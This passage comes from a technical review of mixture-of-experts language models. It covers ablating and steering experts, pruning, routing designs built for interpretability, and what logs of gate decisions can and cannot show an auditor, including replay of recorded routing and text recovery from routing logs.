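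| Category | Change in probability, associated expert barred | Change, random expert barred |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connecting words such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Barring had practically no effect for two of the four associated experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the gate rarely chose them for the test prompts. The control, which barred a random expert, is weak for the same reason. The gate chooses about 12 of 1,024 experts, so a random one would almost never have run anyway. A more informative control would bar an expert that ran on the prompt but had a different label.

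They also rewrote the output vector of the expert for places while letting the gate continue to choose that expert. This cut the probability of place names by 46 percent, twice the drop from barring the expert, and had no effect on control prompts. Compensation could explain the difference, because the gate replaces a barred expert with another one, while a rewritten expert is still chosen and adds the wrong vector.

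### Raising and lowering gate scores

Researchers can also make an expert more likely to run, which tests whether more of its output helps. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, did this for two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. They identify domain experts by the score

S = (1 − H) A

where A is the share of a domain's tokens on which the expert runs. H is the average of −p log p, where p is the expert's gate weight, and is meant to measure how uncertain the gate is. But −p log p is small for very low weights as well as very high ones. With natural logarithms, an expert that runs on every token with a weight of 0.05 gets a score of 0.85, while one with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.65. A domain expert in this sense may therefore contribute very little.

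Driver experts are those that affect the prediction most. Hu and colleagues find them by changing the gate's scores by a fixed amount and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities shift. By this measure, drivers had the most influence in the middle layers.

They then multiplied the selected experts' scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Raising either kind of expert improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Lowering them hurt, as in this test, where the model had to name the emotion in lines of television dialogue:

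| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | accuracy | 51.4% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeekMoE | accuracy | 60.8% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | weighted F1 | 61.3% | 54.2% | 50.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that driver experts matter more, but in Mixtral, lowering the domain experts' scores did slightly more damage. The result for driver experts is also partly due to how they were defined, since the researchers chose them for their sensitivity to such changes. Multiplying a score by 1.2 raises it only if it is positive. A score of −1 becomes −1.2, which makes the expert less likely to run.

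Bandarkar and colleagues provide better evidence that changing a gate's choices can help. They first compared average gate weights for English with those for translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. In most of the four models they studied, routing differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. For Bambara, which the models hardly understand, routing stayed different throughout. The better a model understood a language, the more closely that language's routing in the middle layers matched English routing. The correlation between routing difference and reading comprehension was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

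This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. If a model understands a language poorly, its hidden states for that language will be unlike those for English, and routing will differ as a by-product. So Bandarkar and colleagues changed the routing directly, in four steps:

1. Measure how often each expert runs on English mathematics problems and on general English text.
2. Select the experts in the middle layers whose share of tokens is higher on mathematics by a set margin, such as 30 percentage points.
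3. Give the model mathematics problems in other languages, and raise the selected experts' scores for every token. In the softer version, the increase is half the standard deviation of all the experts' scores. In the harder version, the expert gets the highest score of all, so it always runs.
4. Compare the answers with those of the unchanged model.

They did the same for medicine. The table gives average accuracy in languages other than English.

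| Model | Mathematics, unchanged | Mathematics, steered | Medicine, unchanged | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

The changes are all small gains, and they required raising the scores of only 2 to 23 experts per model. Accuracy on mathematics in English fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all three models, so the gains elsewhere are unlikely to come from a general benefit of running these experts more often. The models probably already used them enough for English.

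The average gain varied widely between languages. In gpt-oss-20b, Swahili gained 9.6 points on mathematics, German 7.6 and Russian 5.6, which together account for nearly 90 percent of the total gain over ten languages. Chinese lost 2.8 points. Each language was tested on 250 problems, so a change of two or three points in a single language means little.

Most variants of the method failed. Switching experts off never helped, and steering layers just outside the middle range made the models worse. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the middle layers are special. But they also tried many settings, and they adjusted the margin and the strength for each model. If they chose these settings using the same problems they report results on, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

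They also found no expert that specialized both in a task and in languages other than English, which they describe as a separation of language from thought. However, the strict margin makes such an overlap unlikely. In Qwen3, only 22 of the 3,584 experts in the middle layers met it for mathematics. If 100 had met it for other languages, chance alone would produce no overlap about half the time.

Steering can have much larger effects in small models. Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the gate's input towards an expert associated with time, and the probability of words about time rose in 43 of 44 prompts, more than quadrupling in the median case. Some prompts, such as "The recipe calls for", were unrelated to time. However, the shift affects every expert's score in the layer. When they steered towards experts for time and for places in the same layer, the probability of words about time rose by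 41 percent, compared with 567 percent when they steered towards the time expert alone. Steering towards two experts in different layers preserved most of both effects.

Researchers have also linked refusal behaviour to small sets of experts.

### Pruning for one task

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model to save memory. It tests in practice how much those parts contribute, because the model must work without the ones that a method judged unimportant. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, for example, removing most of the experts did little harm on prompts but more on the model's answers.

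REAP, a method that Lasby and colleagues published in 2026, removes whole experts. Zhou and colleagues compared the published REAP models with versions they had pruned neuron by neuron, using their own measure of importance, and reported average scores over 11 tests. The "summed" method adds up a neuron's importance over all domains, and the "balanced" method keeps a neuron if it has a large share of the total importance in any one domain.

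| Model and share kept | Intact | REAP, whole experts | Neurons, summed | Neurons, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 78.5 | 60.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |

Neither removing whole experts nor removing individual neurons consistently works better. In Qwen3, removing neurons one by one worked worse than removing experts, which shouldn't happen if an expert is simply a container for unrelated neurons. But the methods also differ in how they rank what to remove and in the texts they use for ranking, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the expert or the neuron is the better unit.

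The averages also hide which abilities each method damaged. REAP preserved coding and problem solving, but the two models kept only 67 and 86 percent of their original performance on question answering. By contrast, when the neuron method removed half the neurons from Qwen3 using the summed ranking, the model kept more than 90 percent of its question-answering performance but solved only 0.6 percent of the HumanEval coding problems.

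Zhou and colleagues then repeated the pruning of Qwen3, except that they ranked the neurons on five domains of free text instead of all eleven sets of calibration texts. With half its neurons again removed, the model now solved 63.4 percent of the HumanEval problems, but its performance on multiple-choice questions fell to 80 percent of the original.

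## Gates designed to be readable

Developers who want readable experts can design for them before training, for example by using far more experts. A layer of 64 or 128 experts has too few to give each fine-grained category of text its own. Lasy and colleagues would expect each expert to specialize in one category if there were as many experts as categories, and a layer of several hundred thousand might be large enough. The argument shows only that experts would no longer have to cover several categories each, and training may still produce experts that do.

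### Choosing among a million experts

A linear gate computes one dot product per expert, so when the experts are tiny and numerous, scoring them all takes far more computation than running the chosen ones. PEER, which Xu Owen He (2024) introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 single-neuron experts in a layer. If the hidden state has d numbers, running one expert takes about 2d multiplications. PEER runs 128 experts per token, which takes about 256d multiplications. A linear gate would need more than 1,000,000d multiplications to score all the experts, about 4,000 times as many.

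PEER avoids this with product keys, a lookup method from 2019. The gate turns the hidden state into a query vector and cuts it into halves q₁ and q₂. It also keeps two lists of 1,024 short vectors. Each expert corresponds to one vector from each list, and its score is the sum of two dot products:

sᵢⱼ = q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · c′ⱼ

The gate then finds the 16 best experts in three steps:

1. Compute the 1,024 dot products for each half of the query.
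2. Keep the 16 highest in each list.
3. Add up the 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs and keep the 16 highest sums.

This selects exactly the same experts as scoring all million. If cᵢ is not among the 16 best in its list, at least 16 other vectors in that list score higher. Pairing each of them with the same c′ⱼ gives at least 16 experts that score higher than expert (i, j), which therefore cannot be in the top 16. The 2,048 half-length dot products take as much computation as 1,024 full-length ones, about a thousandth of what scoring every expert would take.

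PEER selects 128 neurons by repeating the search with eight different queries. The gate still takes more computation than the experts. If the queries were as long as the hidden state, the eight searches would take 8,192d multiplications, 32 times as many as the experts. Shorter queries reduce this number.

On validation text, the gate selected nearly every expert in its enormous pool at least once. The weights were uneven, but no more concentrated than if the gate had spread them equally over about 360,000 experts.

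Product keys reduce the computation needed to look up experts, but not the memory needed to store them. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers, a million one-neuron experts need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer. Xu Owen He designed PEER for efficiency and did not test whether anyone could tell what its experts do.

### Building experts from shared parts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, reduce the storage by assembling experts from parts. A layer has 512 first halves Uᵢ and 512 second halves Vⱼ, and any first half can combine with any second half:

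Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and the formula leaves out constants. Pairing the halves gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each half is a matrix of 16 by 2,048 numbers, so the 1,024 halves hold about 34 million parameters. The same number of separate experts of the same size would need 17 billion. A second version of Monet, which performed better than the first, splits each expert lengthwise so that each part contains half of the neurons.

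Monet's gate gives weights to the two lists of parts separately, then multiplies them. Suppose it gives two first halves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and two second halves weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Experts (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) then have weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The gate cannot run experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also running (1, 2) and (2, 1).

This helps a reader in one way, because 1,024 scores determine everything the gate does for one query. But each expert shares each of its halves with 511 others, so a label for expert (1, 2) describes a combination of halves and may not apply to either half alone.

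Sharing goes further in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024). Each expert is a matrix, and all the matrices in a layer are built from the same R components. Component r reads one number from the input, pᵣ · x, and writes it along a direction wᵣ. An expert's only private possession is a list of R multipliers, mₙᵣ, which set how strongly it uses each component. The layer's output is

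y = Σᵣ (Σₙ gₙ mₙᵣ) (pᵣ · x) wᵣ

where gₙ is the gate weight of expert n. Take a layer with 768 inputs, 3,072 outputs and 256 experts, as in a small GPT-2 model. Separate matrices would need 256 × 768 × 3,072 numbers, or about 604 million. With 576 shared components, the experts need 576 × (256 + 768 + 3,072), or 2.36 million, exactly as many as a single dense layer of that shape.

The gate applies entmax, a relative of softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. Without a top-k choice, training is smooth, and Oldfield and colleagues needed no balancing loss. The small parameter count limits capacity, because a layer that stores no more numbers than a dense one cannot hold 256 times as much knowledge, however many experts it has.

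### Silencing one expert at a time

Oldfield and colleagues tested their experts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned image models with a multilinear mixture near the output, then disabled the experts one at a time and recorded the fraction of its accuracy each class lost. They compared each expert's results with those of an ideal expert, whose removal would eliminate accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged.

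The distance between the lists is 0 for an ideal expert and 1 for an expert whose removal wipes out two classes. The average distance fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

Some of that fall comes simply from splitting the classes among more experts. If 32 experts divide 1,000 classes evenly, each has about 31, and its distance from the ideal is about 5.5 if removing it leaves the model unable to recognize any of them. With 1,024 experts, each has about one class. The distance would fall in the same way if the gate grouped classes at random, because it doesn't measure whether an expert's classes are related. The example images are better evidence of that. One of the 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while experts in a layer of 256 more often handled images with a single theme.

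A second experiment used the gate to correct a bias. A classifier of celebrity photographs identified hair colour correctly for only 41 percent of blond men. Oldfield and colleagues averaged the gate weights over training photographs of blond men, and raised the "blond" score of each new image according to how well its gate weights matched that average. Accuracy for blond men rose to 85 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 percent.

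The gate weights evidently carry enough information to identify this group. But the correction adjusts the output directly and doesn't change the experts, so the experiment gives no evidence about what they compute.

### Removing a subject or a programming language

Park and colleagues tested Monet by removing whole groups of experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability in that subject was at least twice as high as in any other. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers but reuses each set of routing decisions for four layers, which leaves about 1.57 million experts to label. Only about a third qualified for any of the 14 subjects, and the researchers treated the rest as generalists.

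Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on its MMLU questions by an average of 2.7 percentage points, with a range of 0.4 to 5.5. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by only about 0.2 points on average. These other subjects act as a control, which many ablations of ordinary experts lack. The model answers only about 35 percent of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing would get 25 percent, so the removals erased, on average, perhaps a quarter of its accuracy above chance.

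The effect was much larger in a version of Monet trained on code. The table shows the change in pass@100, the estimated percentage of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves.

| Language removed | Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 64,619 | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 81,945 | −20.4 | −1.8 |
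| JavaScript | 175,082 | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | −26.6 | −1.1 |

JavaScript lost three times as many experts as Python, but its performance dropped less than a third as much, so the number of experts removed doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps many of the JavaScript experts handle things that rarely matter for solving a problem.

It is also unclear why the model, without its Python experts, answered one request for a Python function with a C-style main function. It may have lost the ability to solve the problem in Python or to recognize that it should write Python.

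Park and colleagues also ran the subject test on OLMoE, where the damage spread across many subjects. But none of OLMoE's experts met the factor-of-two rule, so the researchers instead removed the expert that was most often the strongest for each subject. The two tests therefore differ in both model and selection rule. The factor-of-two rule also suits Monet's enormous pool of experts, where an expert that runs on a handful of words can easily look exclusive to one subject.

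Removing experts also reduced toxic language. Removing the 4.1 percent whose routing correlated most with toxicity lowered the share of prompts, all chosen to provoke such language, that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 93 to 77 percent. Average performance on eight other tests did not change. Removing 14.4 percent lowered the share to 56 percent but reduced average performance by about one point.

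### Labels for very small experts

Monet's gate clearly uses context, because one expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But the first expert, labeled "Bay Areas", is less specific than its label. Only three of its ten strongest examples are of "Bay", and the other seven are of "Water" in names such as "Portland Water Bureau" and "South Florida Water Management District".

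An expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" has a similar problem. It responds to SO2 and CCl4, but also to "Formula F2", to R3 and R4 in a general formula, and to the hormones T3 and T4. "A letter followed by a number" would describe these examples better. Even a small, consistent expert can be given the wrong label, as the expert for letter groups in OLMoE was.

Park and colleagues also had the model describe its own experts by asking it what each expert's averaged tokens meant. For an expert on cartilage, one answer was "a thin, flexible, and protective membrane". They acknowledge that they have only examples of these descriptions and no scores for their accuracy.

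Monet has 1.57 million experts, 256 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scoring a description of each one on 100 test passages, as in RouterInterp, would take 157 million judgements. Smaller experts may each be easier to describe, but using more of them means more descriptions to check.

### Keeping most neurons silent

Another approach keeps the number of experts the same but activates fewer units inside each one. MoE-X, introduced by Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, does this by changing both the experts and the gate.

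Inside the experts, it uses ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. A neuron with a negative input therefore adds nothing to the output, and a reader can ignore it for that token. GELU, a common alternative, turns −0.5 into about −0.15, so a neuron with that input would still add something.

The gate gives higher scores to experts in which fewer neurons would be active. Across 5,000 sentences, its scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the number of active neurons, so a high score reliably indicated that few neurons would be active. The scores of ordinary top-k gates often did not reflect this number.

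Yang and colleagues tested the two changes on models trained on chess, with two of eight experts active. Chess is convenient because researchers know the true board position. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons' activity reveals that position, and coverage measures how well individual neurons match known properties of the position.

| Experts | Gate | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
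| GELU | ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | favours quiet experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |

ReLU clearly improved reconstruction but slightly lowered coverage. On its own, the new gate barely improved reconstruction and lowered coverage. Yang and colleagues report that it adds a further improvement when the experts use ReLU. This makes sense, because counting active neurons means little if hardly any of them are exactly zero.

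Under this rule, a person can explain the gate's choice by saying that the expert would use few neurons. That explanation describes the network but doesn't identify which property of the text caused so few neurons to be active. At the extreme, the rule would select an expert with no active neurons, which would contribute nothing, so training for good predictions has to counteract that tendency.

### Deciding the division in advance

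Developers can also decide in advance which text each expert learns from. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gives each domain of training text its own expert. The source of a text determines its domain, so the training text must be labeled by source. After training, a developer can mix experts to handle text from an unfamiliar domain, add an expert for a new domain, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain.

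With such a design, people choose each expert's training texts, but knowing those texts is not enough to tell what the expert learned from them. An expert trained on court opinions might store legal rules, or it might mostly store citation formats and the convention of numbering paragraphs, since either would lower the loss on court opinions.

In the Meta-Pi network of 1990, the gate never used the module trained on the speaker MHT, yet the system still recognized his speech almost perfectly. Knowing which speaker the module was trained on would not have let anyone predict when the gate would use it or what the system would lose without it.

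Removing a domain's expert may leave much of the unwanted knowledge in the model if the attention layers or other experts were trained on the same or similar texts. A convincing test would compare the reduced model with one trained without those texts.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that their data had a few large domains, whereas real domains contain many subdomains of very different sizes. A medical expert would cover anatomy, drug names and insurance forms, so the label "medical" would be correct but coarse. They suggest building hierarchies of increasingly specialized experts or letting an algorithm find the domains.

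Quality need not suffer when people choose how to divide inputs among experts. In the testbed of Falke and colleagues, the partly hand-designed reference gate beat every fully learned one. That result may not carry over to ordinary subjects, which share far more words than languages with different scripts do.

Developers can also train a gate to be decisive without specifying what it should separate. Monet has an extra loss that penalizes the gate when its largest weight is small. Making its extra losses five times as strong as usual raised the average largest weight from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowered benchmark scores by less than one point. This makes it clearer which expert part dominated but doesn't make the choice more meaningful, since routing by a hash function is also perfectly decisive.

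### Whether readable designs waste computation

The published comparisons only partly support the objection that a model built for prediction alone would use fewer experts and that the extra experts waste computation.

| Design | Measure | Readable or many-expert design | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEER | perplexity (lower is better) | 16.45 | 18.31 dense; 17.12 with 128 large experts |
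| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | average of eight tests | 47.8% | 48.4% dense |
| Monet, 4.1 billion parameters | average of eight tests | 51.1% | 52.0% dense |
| Multilinear GPT-2 | loss (lower is better) | 2.886–2.893 | 2.876 dense |
| Multilinear image model | accuracy | 71.3% | 70.3% dense |

The PEER models did better than their rivals on the same training budget. When Xu Owen He raised the number of experts from 16,000 to a million and kept 128 active, perplexity fell from 23.5 to 20.6. He also cites a scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues in which loss falls as granularity rises. Granularity is the number of experts among which a fixed amount of active computation is divided. So using very many small experts is not in itself wasteful.

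This reply is limited because only one layer in each PEER model had the million experts, and training Monet's 1.3-billion-parameter dense counterpart takes roughly 40 times as much computation as the largest PEER run. Gains also levelled off as more experts ran per token. Models that use the same amount of computation can also differ in size. Park and colleagues calculated that putting PEER layers throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters, all of which have to be held in memory.

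Monet and the multilinear mixtures avoid that memory requirement but give up the main advantage of sparse mixtures. Monet computes all of its parts for every token and uses the gate only to combine them. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version needs 8 percent more arithmetic than the dense model it is compared with, and 29 percent more if each layer computes its own routing.

An ordinary mixture is therefore the more demanding comparison. After 100 billion training tokens, the same number that Monet had, OLMoE averaged 50.2 percent on the eight tests with about 1.3 billion active parameters. That is 2.4 points above the Monet model with similar active computation. The 4.1-billion-parameter Monet scored 51.1 percent, but with about three times as many active parameters as OLMoE. The training texts differ, and OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters in total, so the 2.4-point gap is only a rough estimate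 of how much Monet's design lowers scores.

Whether the special designs are worth that drawback depends on how readable ordinary mixtures already are. Herbst and colleagues argue that standard experts already have the properties these designs aim to produce, which would make them unnecessary. RouterInterp's evidence that standard experts serve many unrelated features counts against this claim. A direct answer would require the same labelling test on Monet, a multilinear mixture and an ordinary mixture, all trained with the same data and computation.

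## Keeping and checking a record of gate decisions

Anyone who runs the model can record a gate's choices, even if nobody can explain them. If a company keeps this record so that an auditor can later check how its model processed a text, a list of the chosen experts' numbers would not be enough.

| Entry in the log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Expert 5 may have different parameters after an update |
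| Layer and token position | Each layer has its own experts, and the gate chooses separately for each token |
| Chosen experts | They are the decision itself |
| Gate weights | The list of experts doesn't show how much each one counted |
| Balancing bias, if any | The chosen experts may not have the highest scores |
| Dropped tokens | A full expert does not process every token the gate sends it |
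| Software, hardware and number format | Rounding can change the choice |

Recording the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest skipped score, with any bias included, would also help an auditor tell a clear choice from a near tie. Score errors smaller than half the gap cannot change the choice, but *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) notes that capacity limits can still change which experts run.

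Some models restrict the choice further. DeepSeek-V3 divides the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups and sends a token to at most four of them, which limits traffic between machines. It ranks the groups by the sum of their two highest scores. Suppose the highest-scoring expert in a layer scores 0.9 and the next best in its group scores 0.1, so the group's total is 1.0. If four other groups each have two experts at 0.6, their totals are 1.2, so those groups are chosen and the highest-scoring expert doesn't run. An auditor who didn't know this rule would mistake the log entry for an error.

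### The size of a log for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three have gates. Each of these 58 gates picks 8 of 256 experts, which allows about 410 trillion different sets. Since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, recording one set takes at most about 48.5 bits, and recording all 58 takes at most about 2,800 bits per token. Identifying the token takes only 17 bits, because the vocabulary has 129,280 entries, according to *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3_modulev3*, Modular's documentation of a software version of the model. The limit of four groups reduces the number of possible sets to about 72 trillion, which lowers the maximum to 46.0 bits per layer and about 2,670 per token.

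A simple file would be somewhat larger. With one byte per expert number, the choices take 464 bytes per token, and gate weights stored in 16 bits add another 928. A million tokens would need about 1.4 gigabytes, while the token IDs alone would take about two megabytes.

Training software already handles logs like this. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report from RadixArk on its training system, puts the log for a 32,000-token text at roughly 60 megabytes, with 60 layers and eight experts per token. The system stores each expert's number in 32 bits, although 8 bits are enough for 256 experts.

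### Whether a second run gives the same log

An auditor could check a log by running the same text through the same model again, but the two logs may not match. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Software uses routines with different orders of addition depending on the hardware and the batch size. The same program can therefore give a text slightly different scores when other users' requests share the batch. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a slight difference in scores is enough to change which one runs.

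Researchers have measured the effect in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and updates to the model make the better answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with fast inference software and calculate the updates with separate training software. For *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference program SGLang. They fed the same tokens to the training program Megatron and compared the experts chosen in the two programs.

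The two programs disagreed on about 10 percent of decisions, where a decision is the choice of experts for one token at one layer. For 94 percent of tokens, they disagreed in at least one of the 48 layers. Differing decisions usually differed by a single expert, so on average only about six of the 384 picks per token (8 in each of 48 layers) differed, or 1.6 percent. The disagreements also clustered on certain tokens. If each decision had independently had a 10 percent chance of differing, 99.4 percent of tokens would have been affected.

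The average number of differing experts rose from 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in the 37th, then fell in the last few layers. Digits and symbols for calculation were among the least stable tokens, and "0" had 17 differing picks on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may be because calculation makes hidden states change more sharply. All their texts were mathematics problems.

A mismatch of this size is therefore not evidence that someone altered the log or the model. An auditor would first have to find out how much two runs differ when nothing has been altered.

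In this kind of training, one token can have two correct log entries. If developers update the model halfway through an answer, the software usually processes the first half again with the new parameters, and the gates may choose different experts. A complete log needs both choices, because the first set of experts produced the words and the second produced the stored attention data that later words depend on.

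### Replaying the recorded choices

Ma and colleagues also used the log to reduce the mismatch. In their method, Rollout Routing Replay, the training software runs the experts that the inference software recorded instead of choosing its own. It still calculates the weights by applying softmax to its own scores for the recorded experts.

Suppose the inference software gives experts A, B and C scores of 2, 0.99 and 1, so a top-2 gate picks A and C. The training software computes scores of 2, 1 and 0.99 and would pick A and B. Replay makes it run A and C, but it still weights them using its own scores, so C's weight is 0.267 instead of the 0.269 used in inference.

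The table compares the probabilities that the two programs gave to the same tokens. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The last two columns count the tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two.

| Model | KL divergence, no replay | KL divergence, replay | Tokens per million, no replay | Tokens per million, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00137 | 0.00070 | 254 | 5.8 |
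| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 0.00406 | 0.00117 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.00103 | 0.00050 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight | 0.00037 | 0.00019 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay eliminated at least 90 percent of the large discrepancies in every model, but it only about halved the KL divergence in three of the four. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that hidden states, gate weights and later layers can still differ when the experts are the same. The remaining divergence in Qwen3 was close to the 0.00064 of a dense model, Qwen3-8B. A log of chosen experts therefore lets an auditor repeat a run about as closely as with a dense model, though not exactly. An exact match requires software that rounds identically in both runs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, cite projects that have achieved this for training and inference.

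The mismatch can seriously damage training, because an update may go to an expert that had no part in producing the token. When Ma and colleagues made one update per batch, three of their four runs without replay collapsed within 105 steps, while none of the four with replay collapsed within 180 steps. Freezing the gates' parameters did not prevent collapse, which came at around step 120.

Later reports differ on how much replay matters. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important mixture-specific change for keeping reinforcement learning stable. That model runs one expert per token, so a different choice replaces the layer's entire routed output. *Relax* (2026) reports that replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38 percent, but rewards rose in the same way with and without it. RadixArk left replay off in its main demonstration of training a 744-billion-parameter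 model. Generation and training ran at the same time there, and *Miles v0.1* notes that replay may have little effect in such cases because the mismatch has many other causes.

Recorded choices also go out of date. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why the experts can differ. The two programs calculate differently, and the model changes between generating an answer and learning from it. Replay also hides the second difference, because it makes the gate repeat choices it might no longer make. *PR2* (2026) therefore tries to predict how the gate will change and replays the predicted choices.

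Jin and colleagues object to replay because an expert that the current gate would choose gets no update from a token if the old log leaves it out. They use the log only to compare the two programs. For each answer and layer, they calculate each expert's share of the picks, u(e) during generation and u′(e) during training, and then the distance

d = ½ Σₑ |u(e) − u′(e)|

If one expert's share falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another's rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the distance between the old and new shares is 0.10. The method averages this distance over the layers, compares answers of similar length, and discards the 8 percent with the highest averages.

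With generation and training running at the same time, filtering gave an average accuracy of 65.4 percent on two mathematics competitions, against 60.9 with replay. But the filtering runs also used a second correction, which reweights tokens by their probabilities, and the replay runs did not. That correction alone gave 59.9 percent. No run discarded a random 8 percent of answers, so some of the gain might come from discarding answers, regardless of which ones.

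The distance can also miss changes. If one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, the shares stay the same and d is zero, though both decisions changed. To check whether individual decisions match, an auditor has to compare them token by token.

### What a log reveals about the text

Expert choices depend so strongly on the tokens that a network can reconstruct most of the text from them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 32 tokens. For each token they recorded only which four of the 32 experts ran in each of the 24 layers, without scores or weights. They then trained a network to reconstruct the text from this log. On 10 million new tokens, it predicted 91.2 percent correctly. A simpler network that processed each token's entries separately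 predicted 63.1 percent correctly.

The log can hold more than enough information to identify each token. Choosing 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers gives up to 363 bits per token, while identifying one of this model's 201,088 possible tokens takes 17.6 bits. Gates use some sets of experts far more often than others, which lowers the actual total. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the information in each layer's choices, and their estimates add up to 206 bits. That is still an upper limit, because some of the information in one layer's choices is repeated in another's.

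The conditions were favourable because the network had complete logs from every layer and many matching pairs of text and log from the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test it on another model, measure its accuracy with only some of the layers, or study longer texts systematically. When they replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, accuracy fell, but the network still recovered some of the text.

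They recommend protecting routing logs as carefully as the text itself. A company that deletes its users' messages but keeps the logs may still be able to recover most of the words. Totals for each expert over many texts should reveal much less about any one message, and they are enough to check how heavily each expert is used.

The reconstruction also shows that a log can contain a lot of information without explaining what any expert does or why the gate chose it. The network only had to learn which patterns of experts go with which tokens.

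### Which audit questions a log can settle

| Question | Can the log settle it? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this expert run on this token? | Yes, if it records dropped tokens | Nothing |
| Are some experts idle or overloaded? | Yes | Nothing |
| Was the choice close? | Only if it includes the gap in scores | Nothing |
| Has routing changed since an update? | Yes, on identical texts | A measure of how much two runs of one version differ |
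| Why did the gate choose this expert? | No | The hidden states and a tested description of what the gate responds to |
| What did the expert contribute? | No | The expert's output, and an ablation to test its effect |
| Why did the model give this answer? | No | Experiments on the whole model |

Developers already use routing records to find idle experts. *MixtureKit* (2025), a software package for building mixtures, includes a viewer that colours each token by expert. According to the package's report, the viewer has helped detect underused experts and collapse. It also averages each expert's weight over the layers, which makes sense only if experts with the same number correspond across layers, as they can when developers build a mixture from several complete models.

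To check whether an update changed the gate's decisions, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same texts with the same software. If the company instead compares last month's traffic with this month's, any difference may come from a change in the users rather than the model. The software must match because switching it alone changed 10 percent of decisions in the test by Ma and colleagues. The comparison also works only if the company made the new version by training the old one further. If it trained the new version from scratch, experts with the same number in the two versions don't correspond to each other.

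A real shift in routing may not affect what users see. Jin and colleagues point out that if two experts return the same vector for an input and have the same weight, exchanging them changes the log but not the prediction. An expert can also change internally while routing stays nearly constant, as Zhou and colleagues saw in OLMoE, and the log would not record that change.

Suppose a bank's model recommends rejecting a loan, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's postcode affected the recommendation. The auditor can test this by changing the postcode and running the model again, which requires access to the model but not to the log of gate decisions. The log would list the experts that processed the postcode whether or not the postcode affected the recommendation.
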